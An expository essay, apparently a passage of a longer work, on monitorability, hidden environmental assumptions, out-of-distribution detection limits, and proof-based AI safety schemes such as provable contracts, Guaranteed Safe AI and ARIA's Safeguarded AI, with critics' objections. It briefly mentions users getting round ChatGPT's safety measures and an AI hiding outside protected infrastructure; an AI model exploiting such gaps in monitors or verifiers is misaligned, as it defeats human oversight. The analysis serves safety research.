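Suppose a car is waiting to turn onto a busy road, and its designers have proved that it will complete the turn, assuming that a gap in traffic will always eventually appear. If the car has seen 40 gaps in the past hour, gaps may keep appearing forever, which would make the assumption true, or traffic may become continuous from now on, which would make it false. Longer observation cannot rule out either possibility. A monitor could confirm that at least 40 gaps appear, or any other fixed number, but the assumption requires gaps to keep appearing forever.

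Researchers call a property *monitorable* if observing a run can settle whether it is true. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, credits the notion to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart later gave a widely used definition. They call a finite observation *ugly* if the monitor's verdict will stay "unknown" however long monitoring continues, and a property monitorable if it has no ugly observations. The traffic assumption is not monitorable under this definition, because every finite observation is ugly for it.

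Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, compare this definition with a weaker one, often attributed to Pnueli and Zaks, under which a property is monitorable if at least one possible observation would settle it. One example is the claim that either the traffic light is green at the next step or gaps will always eventually appear. A green light at that step settles the claim, but after a red light no observation can, so the claim is monitorable only under the weaker definition. Designers usually discard such properties, but Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, argue that a monitor can still verify them partially.

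Even the stricter definition doesn't ensure that a monitor detects every violation. Suppose the assumption is that gaps always eventually appear and no vehicle ever exceeds 40 m/s. A speeding vehicle could refute this at any time, so no observation is ugly. But if gaps stop appearing and nobody speeds, the assumption is false and the monitor never detects it. Engineers who need to detect every violation can use *safety properties*, whose violations always become certain after a finite time. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* lists several researchers who count only these properties as monitorable.

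Adding a deadline turns the traffic assumption into a safety property. If the designers assume that a gap appears in every 60-second period, 60 seconds without a gap refutes the assumption, but the car still can't confirm it in advance. At a junction, a false assumption only delays the car, which can keep waiting or choose another route. A car already braking on the assumption that grip will last for 50 m can't do either when the grip fails.

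### Checking predicted futures

A monitor can check predictions of the next few seconds, even though it can't observe them yet. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes rules that pair a condition on the past with a requirement on the future. For example, if a pedestrian has been at the kerb within the last two seconds, the car must stay at least 1 m away from that person for the next three seconds.

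At each step, the car's controller gives the monitor one or more predicted trajectories for the car and its surroundings. The monitor uses the observed history to determine which rules apply, then identifies the trajectories that break them. The controller can choose its next action from the remaining trajectories.

The monitor processes each predicted trajectory backwards, from its last state to the present. This turns requirements on the future into conditions on the past, so the same software can check both. Ulus reports that the software takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation, but a system may generate thousands of trajectories with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking 2,000 trajectories of 300 states would take 60 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 1.2 m.

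Each verdict applies to a predicted trajectory, and the real one may differ. If the controller predicts that the pedestrian will wait, the trajectory may pass every check, but the car may still hit the pedestrian if they step out. The monitor may also reject a safe action because the controller wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will step out. Ulus takes the predictions as given and doesn't analyse what happens when they are wrong. A passed check therefore supports only the claim that the car will meet the requirement if the prediction is correct.

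Engineers can allow for some error by adding a margin. If the predicted distance to the pedestrian is wrong by at most 0.5 m, a predicted distance of 1.5 m ensures a real distance of at least 1 m. The limit of 0.5 m is another environmental assumption.

The controller also has to use the verdicts correctly, by holding its speed only if every plausible prediction passes. Suppose it makes two predictions for holding its speed, one in which the pedestrian waits and one in which the pedestrian steps out, and only the first passes. Holding its speed would then be a mistake. A guardrail makes the same mistake if it approves a booking because one possible fee fits the budget. Even if every prediction passes, the pedestrian may do something that none of them included.

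### Conditions that only an action would test

A car that holds a steady speed on a straight road uses little of its tyres' grip, so its speed readings can be almost the same on dry tarmac and on ice. Braking gently at 1 m/s² shows that at least 1 m/s² of deceleration was available at that place and moment, but not whether 5 m/s² was.

In an abstract example from Bollig, a hidden fault occurs, normal readings continue for a while, and then a different reading reveals the fault. The observer always detects the fault eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. Worn brakes are similar if the wear shows only when the car next brakes hard. Test braking at regular intervals would limit the delay.

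With an accurate enough speed sensor, a test lasting 0.1 s would show that the car could brake at 5 m/s² on the 2 m of road it had just covered. It wouldn't show that the next 40 m had the same grip, or that the brakes would stay effective as they heated up during a four-second stop. Frequent tests would also jolt the passengers and might surprise the driver behind. Test braking is therefore more useful for checking the brakes, which usually wear slowly, than for checking the road, which can change within a few metres.

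The car can estimate grip indirectly, without braking, from air temperature, rain, wheel slip during acceleration or reports from vehicles ahead. But each estimate depends on a model that relates the signal to grip. For example, an air temperature of 4 °C doesn't rule out ice on a shaded bridge.

The designers can also assume less grip. If they assume the car can brake at only 1 m/s², roughly what it might manage on ice, it must drive no faster than about 9.5 m/s to stop within 50 m. That is less than half its speed on the dry road. They could apply this limit only at temperatures near freezing, but the car would then depend on the thermometer and on the rule for when ice can form.

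### Facts hidden from the sensors

Suppose a van is parked beside the road, and a child may or may not be standing behind it. If the car's readings are identical in both cases, a monitor that uses only those readings must give the same verdict in both. Either definite verdict, "somebody is there" or "nobody is there", would be false in one of the cases. Under Bollig's definition, a monitor may return "true" only if the property holds in every run that fits the observations, so here it must return "unknown".

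To get a definite verdict, engineers have to exclude one of the worlds by assumption. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta do this in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* by using a model of the system, so that the monitor considers only the runs that the model permits.

For example, suppose a car can't measure the pressure in its brake lines but has a warning lamp that, according to the model, comes on within one second of a pressure loss. If the lamp has stayed off, an ordinary monitor still returns "unknown", because the lines may have lost pressure at any time. A monitor that uses the model can rule out a loss more than one second ago.

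If the lamp has burnt out, the readings stay the same and the monitor reaches the same conclusion, which may now be false. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (2021), points out that the monitor can also check whether the readings fit the model. This doesn't expose the broken lamp while the car drives steadily, because the model predicts that the lamp stays off when the brakes work. If the model also covers braking, a weak response while the lamp is off would contradict it, but the monitor would detect this only when the car needed to brake.

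The follow-up paper also notes that unmonitorable properties may become monitorable under assumptions. Suppose the traffic lights farther up the road create a gap in traffic at least once every 90 seconds. If the model includes this, the monitor can immediately return "true" for the traffic assumption. The verdict is wrong if the lights get stuck on green, though 90 seconds without a gap would show that the model is false.

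*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows that assumptions can also help a monitor make better use of noisy sensors. Suppose one measurement puts a car's braking deceleration between 3.5 and 9.5 m/s², and the next puts it between 5.2 and 11.2 m/s². The first measurement alone doesn't settle whether the car can brake at 5 m/s². If the engineers assume that the deceleration was the same both times, it must lie between 5.2 and 9.5 m/s², so the monitor can change its first verdict to "true". That verdict could be wrong if the car crossed from ice to dry tarmac between the measurements.

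No reliable model can rule out a child behind a van, but a car can slow down as if a child were there. At 5 m/s on a dry road, the car can react and stop within 5 m.

### Conditions that nobody represented

The LiDAR certificate has no field for grip, and it would also pass if the road led onto a bridge that was about to collapse. Engineers could add fields for grip and the bridge's strength, but they couldn't list everything that might go wrong. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called this the *qualification problem*. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and any list of such conditions would be incomplete.

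McCarthy's solution, *circumscription*, lets a program assume that the only problems preventing the boat from working are those that follow from the facts the program has. If someone adds that the boat leaks, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat works. This is practical for planning but dangerous in a certificate from an untrusted controller, which could make the boat appear safe by leaving out the leak.

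Engineers can also try to detect unfamiliar situations without naming them in advance, by training an out-of-distribution detector on familiar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this can work in theory. They consider a detector *learnable* if, as the training data grow, its expected error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. This must happen at a rate that holds for every environment under consideration. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection is not learnable under either of these sets of conditions:

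- The environments include every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and the available rules include at least two that divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar differently.
- Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, but the environments include every pair that meets this condition. Some rule can reject any given input, there is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept, and the rules have a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination.

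Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs makes detection impossible because the training data don't show how common the unfamiliar ones will be. Suppose a wet road is familiar, an icy one is unfamiliar, and the two look identical to the camera. The best rule accepts the image if 10% of these roads are icy and rejects it if 90% are. The training images are the same in both cases, so a detector that learns to accept them will be wrong 90% of the time when 90% of the roads are icy.

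*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough for reliable detection, even if the detector can use any rule. Any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two. If a fraction α of inputs is unfamiliar, no learning method has an expected error below α(1 − α) in every environment without overlap. With α = 0.1, this limit is 9%. Accepting every input gives an error of 10%, so in the worst case a detector improves on having none by at most one percentage point.

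These results concern very broad classes of environments, and detection can be learnable in narrower ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every familiar one. The detector accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example. If the familiar data also lie within a region of known maximum size, the same number of training examples is enough for every such environment. Fang and colleagues find that detection can also be learnable when inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible familiar distributions. Each familiar distribution must then have a single rule that is nearly optimal both for the familiar data and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

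Real detectors may work because the data they receive satisfy conditions like these, but training data can't show how far away unfamiliar data will be. Using a detector to check one environmental assumption therefore introduces another. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about detectors that adjust their alarm thresholds using unlabelled data. It constructs two worlds in which the detector receives statistically identical data, so the detector needs a further assumption to tell them apart.

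Many detectors also reduce each input to a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if different inputs can share a score, some changes in the data leave the distribution of scores unchanged. The detector then raises alarms on the changed data no more often than on familiar data. For example, a detector that measures only average brightness can't distinguish two sets of images with the same distribution of average brightness, whatever they show. Comparing predicted and measured movement may still reveal a side wind that such a detector misses, but only after the wind has moved the car.

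### Events too rare to observe

Some assumptions concern how often something happens. Suppose a proof assumes that lorries shed their loads in front of the car at most once per 100 million miles. If the true rate were ten times higher, a car would still have a 99% chance of driving 100,000 miles without this happening. Driving that far without such an event is therefore almost no evidence for the assumption.

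The same problem affects attempts to prove safety by test driving, and it explains the 275 million miles that Jackson and colleagues cite. The figure starts from a US rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had this rate, written λ, and deaths occurred independently, the probability of no deaths in n miles would be about e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that the car's rate is lower, testers need this probability to be at most 5%:

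e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Demonstrating a rate of exactly one death per 100 million miles would require about 300 million test miles. The calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. After one death, the testers would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in 275 days. But if the manufacturer changes the software every 30 days, each version drives only 30 million miles. If nobody dies in that distance, the testers can claim with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 10 per 100 million miles, roughly nine times the human rate. To count miles driven with earlier versions, they have to assume that the update didn't make the car more dangerous.

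A change of surroundings has a similar effect. If 2% of the 275 million miles were driven in snow, the testers have only 5.5 million miles of evidence about snow. Even with no deaths in those miles, the death rate in snow could be as high as 54 per 100 million miles. The overall result might still be valid for the original mix of weather, but it wouldn't support using the car in a region where it snows for much of the year.

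Engineers can get evidence faster by counting more frequent events, such as emergency stops that begin too late. About 30,000 miles without one would show, with 95% confidence, that they occur less than once per 10,000 miles. To turn this into a claim about deaths, engineers need to know what fraction of late stops are fatal. If the car made one late stop per 10,000 miles, at most about one in 9,200 of them could be fatal for it to match the human death rate. The actual fraction is hard to measure because fatal stops are rare, and the count leaves out deaths in which the car never braked.

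## Can proofs about a world model make AI safe in an open world?

Testing an AI system can't show that it will never do something catastrophic, just as test driving can't show that a very rare accident is rare enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. They and other researchers want developers to prove that an AI's actions are safe. Such a proof needs a *world model*, a description of how the environment behaves and responds to the AI's actions. Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate one.

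### Hardware that refuses to act without a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof-carrying code from packet filters to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. Their main mechanism is the *provable contract*, secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. A graphics processor would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesizer would not start without a proof of safety. If terrorists tried to use AI to design and spread a virus, they would face such a check at every stage, from the design software to the drones that would spread it.

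The AI may write both the program and its proof, but people write the checker and control the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of Python. They argue that this method works however intelligent the AI is, because no system can prove a false theorem.

They also claim that this is the only path to controllable AGI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it that a powerful AI may find. This is right for a computer whose states and inputs the axioms describe completely, but not for a car on a road. Without an axiom about grip, nobody can prove that the car stops within 50 m, because the other axioms are also true of an icy road. If the road is actually dry,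 the car always stops in time, so a missing proof may mean only that the axioms leave out a fact, and not that the system is dangerous.

Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* describes a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add numbers and an automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly. This is evidence that people can replace a simple network with verified code, but it is little evidence about world models, because the correctness of addition doesn't depend on an environment.

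### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro also helped write, describes a broader family of approaches. Each has a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces the guarantee. The certificate is either a proof that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In one example, an AI that screens DNA sequences has to verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structures relate to disease.

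Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain implicit assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rely on intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardized tests |
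| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomized tests |
| 4 | Models verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks that recognize human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | A search that also uses the AI's internal states |
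| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Tests with a known limit on what they have missed |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

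They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. But a strong verifier can't make up for a poor world model, because a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator. Level 5 in the world-model column allows no environmental assumptions, so only claims that hold without them can reach it. The claim about the car's stopping distance can't, because it is false on ice.

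Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate and having a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. The braking car works in much the same way.

### What has become of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs it. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

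ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have trained AI models for this work and moved the money to software tools. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without its help. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

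Its planned tools include a common language for world models, specifications and certificates, and a database that can reject any change submitted without a valid proof. Ammann's thesis sets out aims rather than results. It cites HACMS, an earlier American programme, as evidence that the approach can work. In HACMS, verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. ARIA has since announced £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in use, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

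Ammann's reasons for starting with cybersecurity are its urgency and technical promise. Cybersecurity also needs less of a world model than driving or medicine. A proof about a network program can cover any message an attacker might send, so nobody has to predict what attackers will do. The proof must still assume that the hardware works and that the attacker has no other way in.

### A proof relates a program to a model

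The main objection to these proposals predates them. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), addressed to a symposium in Budapest on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith asked whether people could sleep more easily if the programs that control nuclear warning and launch systems were all proved correct. He answered no, for the following reasons.

1. Designers first form a model of the problem, then write the program in terms of that model.
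2. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets a specification, which the designers have also written in terms of the model.
3. The program's outputs take effect in the real world, which contains things that the model leaves out.
4. The proof therefore can't rule out a disaster caused by a difference between the model and the world.

Smith refers to a false alarm in 1960, when an American radar station in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. The program would have raised the same alarm even if its designers had proved that it raised an alarm whenever it received echoes of the specified kind.

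Peter Ladkin disputes the argument and calls Smith's conclusion drastic. He takes Smith to mean that a system designed from a model can't be verified rigorously at all. The four steps support a narrower claim, that a verification can be rigorous and still leave the match between model and world unproved. Engineers may be able to provide evidence for that match with measurements.

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave's work on requirements helps engineers find where such support is needed. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment. A *specification* is a restricted requirement that tells a programmer how the machine must behave, so that the programmer needs no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson and Zave, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, add that it may mention only things that the machine shares with its environment,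 such as sensor readings and commands, and may constrain only those that the machine controls. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the resulting test as the Zave–Jackson validation formula, which one can write as

W, S ⊢ R

The requirement R follows from the specification S together with facts W about the world. Rushby's theorem for assurance cases has the same form.

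In the radar case, R might be that the alarm sounds only when missiles are approaching. The machine can't observe missiles and shares only the echoes and the alarm with its surroundings, so S has to be about those. For example, S might be that the alarm sounds only when certain echoes arrive. R doesn't follow from S alone, but it does follow if W includes the statement that only approaching missiles produce such echoes. That statement is false because the moon produces them too.

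The formula shows designers where the unproved facts have to enter. Whenever R mentions something that the machine doesn't share with its environment, W must connect it to something that the machine does share. For a sensor, W connects the world to a reading, as with missiles and echoes. For an actuator, it connects a command to its effect, as with the order to brake and a deceleration of 5 m/s². Seater and Jackson, in *Problem Frame Transformations*, turn this into a procedure that rewrites a requirement as a specification step by step and records the assumption behind each step. (This is Daniel Jackson, who also worked on certified control.)

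The procedure can't establish whether an assumption is true. A reviewer who read "only approaching missiles produce such echoes" would still have had to realize that the moon could produce them too, but writing the assumption down at least lets a reviewer question it.

### Objections to the world model, and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applies Smith's distinction to both recent proposals. He describes how engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software but had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

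For a car, Dalrymple and colleagues would model the other components, nearby people and vehicles, and the weather as well as the software. Dickson also writes that proponents mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero, but the definition in the 2024 paper accepts a bound on the probability of failure. His objection still applies, because a probability calculated from a model of the weather can be no more accurate than that model.

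People and other living things are much harder to model than weather on a stretch of road. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm someone, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the entire body for years. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which had about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biology required "wildly past the state of the art".

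One reply is to choose narrower tasks. A commenter on Dickson's article points out that the proposals include DNA synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes that example, but also one in which an AI must limit the risk of harmful use for any sequence it considers. The commenter's defence works for a list of known pathogens but doesn't answer Dickson's objection for sequences that nobody has studied.

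To handle human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a model that allows a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must confirm that the AI is safe whichever behaviour occurs. This is sound if the set contains what people actually do, but the verifier rejects more of the AI's useful actions as the set grows.

They also accept that the model may be wrong and propose to include that possibility in the guarantee. If the chance of a modelling error is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, they put the probability that the system stays safe at no less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a robot takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million. After an hour, or 36,000 steps, the bound is about 96.5%. The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there were no earlier errors. More importantly, someone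 has to supply ε, and in an open environment there may be no data to calculate it from.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening the period that each certificate covers. A one-second certificate for this robot has a bound of 99.999%, but an hour requires 3,600 of them, which together again give 96.5%. The overall risk falls only if each certificate uses new measurements that can reveal an error in the model. The two sides nearly agree about short periods, since Dickson expects real-time proofs about approximate world models to make cars and drones safer.

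#### What physics can guarantee

In the discussion of Dickson's article on LessWrong, a web forum, Omohundro objects to the claim that physics has no complete set of rules. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known laws describe everything in ordinary experience, up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Another participant answers that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and choose them by experiment rather than deriving them from those laws. In his view, someone who knew only the fundamental laws couldn't predict in detail how water freezes under pressure.

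Both can be right, because laws that are complete in principle may be useless for a particular calculation. Physics helps a checker most where it gives a simple limit. For example, a vehicle's motor and gears may limit its speed whatever its software does, but no such limit exists for the effect of a new molecule on the body.

Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), adds that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within conditions where scientists have confirmed today's theories. This is a good answer for a warehouse or a laboratory, where ordinary problems such as a wet floor or a wrong label are a much bigger concern than unknown physics.

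#### Whether the starting data are true

Even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the world. Dickson illustrates how much data that could take with a project that mapped about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would infer such facts from data and allow for uncertainty. The result would be statistical evidence, which rests on the usual assumption that the data resemble the cases where people will use the result.

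Tegmark and Omohundro list "provably valid sensors" among the problems still to solve. They suggest comparing several sensors, but this doesn't help if something makes them all give false readings.

#### Side effects and other machines

A participant in the LessWrong discussion describes a program that exchanges harmless-looking messages with an internet database and triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the program damages nothing, its author would need a model of every system it might contact. Omohundro replies that his aim is to protect the infrastructure. Engineers would prove that no sequence of messages from a specified class of attackers could break the database. They would not have to foresee what each program will do, but every important system would need its own proof. He accepts that the transition could be very hard and that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure is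 a potentially huge problem.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a DNA synthesizer is the machine the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This can protect a machine after it leaves the factory, but buyers must still trust the factory. Ammann lists this question among those the ARIA programme has yet to answer.

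#### Can AI build the model?

Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, but sees little sign that it will soon help much with modelling the world. Proof-finding has advanced quickly. Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in minutes, and ARIA dropped its training programme because it expected AI to gain such abilities anyway. Neither fact shows that AI can supply a reliable model of the human body.

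Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI capable of threatening humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict only that one plan will work, and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof must cover everything the model allows. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

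Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because reviewers can challenge a written assumption. Testing is useful for another reason, which is that a car on a real road can meet hazards that no designer listed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend developing both approaches.

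### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries shelves through a warehouse at 2 m/s and must never hit a person while moving. It reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops within 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m, after 1.1 s. The designers assume only that people move at up to 1.6 m/s, without predicting where they will walk. A person can therefore come 1.76 m closer before the robot stops, so the robot must start braking when anyone is within about 3 m. If people may run at 4 m/s, the distance rises to 5.6 m.

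The owner can also change the surroundings, for example by fencing off the area and fitting gates that cut the robot's power when they open. At a blind corner where a person could appear 1 m away, the robot can slow to about 0.75 m/s.

| Assumption | Evidence that a checker could examine | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can brake at 2 m/s² | A signed record of today's brake test on this floor | Whether the floor could get wet or oily before the next test |
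| Nobody is within 3 m | A recent, signed laser scan without large gaps | Whether the scanner detects people in every posture and kind of clothing |
| Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s | Records of how fast people have moved in the past | Whether someone will run in an emergency |
| Nobody has entered the fenced area | Signed signals from the gates | Whether someone could climb the fence |
| A stationary robot is harmless | A measurement showing that its load is balanced | Whether the requirement omits a danger, such as blocking a fire exit |

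Most of the facts in W are local and measurable, and the owner can make several of them true. Safety engineers already make judgements like those in the last column about machinery, and a proof helps by showing which ones the robot's safety depends on.

### An AI that advises on biology

Suppose a laboratory uses an AI to design DNA, and its synthesizer accepts an order only with a certificate that the sequence contains nothing from a signed list of dangerous sequences. A checker can confirm this by comparing text, which requires no model of biology, and the result doesn't depend on what the world is like. The checker can also confirm that the list is the latest version. The laboratory can test the synthesizer by sequencing samples of its output.

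The protection this offers depends on whether the list includes every sequence that matters and whether a customer could get around the check by using another supplier. Experts have to judge both, and they can't list a sequence whose danger nobody has discovered.

Written advice is harder to certify, because it must not help anyone cause serious harm. For the robot, allowing for every human movement requires only 1.76 m of extra space, since a person can't go far in 1.1 s. A reader of scientific advice may have months to act and can combine the advice with other information. If the model allows readers to do anything, the verifier rejects almost every useful answer, because each leads to harm in some case. To let useful answers through, designers must exclude some behaviours or estimate how likely they are, and both require judgement about people.

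A probabilistic guarantee has a similar weakness. Suppose the risk of serious harm from an answer is one in a billion according to the model, but experts think there is a 1% chance that the model omits an important way of causing harm. If they can't bound the risk in that case, the overall bound they can defend is about 1%, ten million times weaker. A better proof wouldn't improve that bound. Ammann acknowledges that verification of scientific models in fields such as epidemiology may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness.

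A checker could still confirm simpler facts, such as that an answer's calculations are right, that it cites the current version of a database, or that the user has passed an identity check. The laboratory could also restrict the AI to procedures that experts have approved for a contained facility. A program could check each choice against the approved list, but the AI could then no longer propose new experiments.
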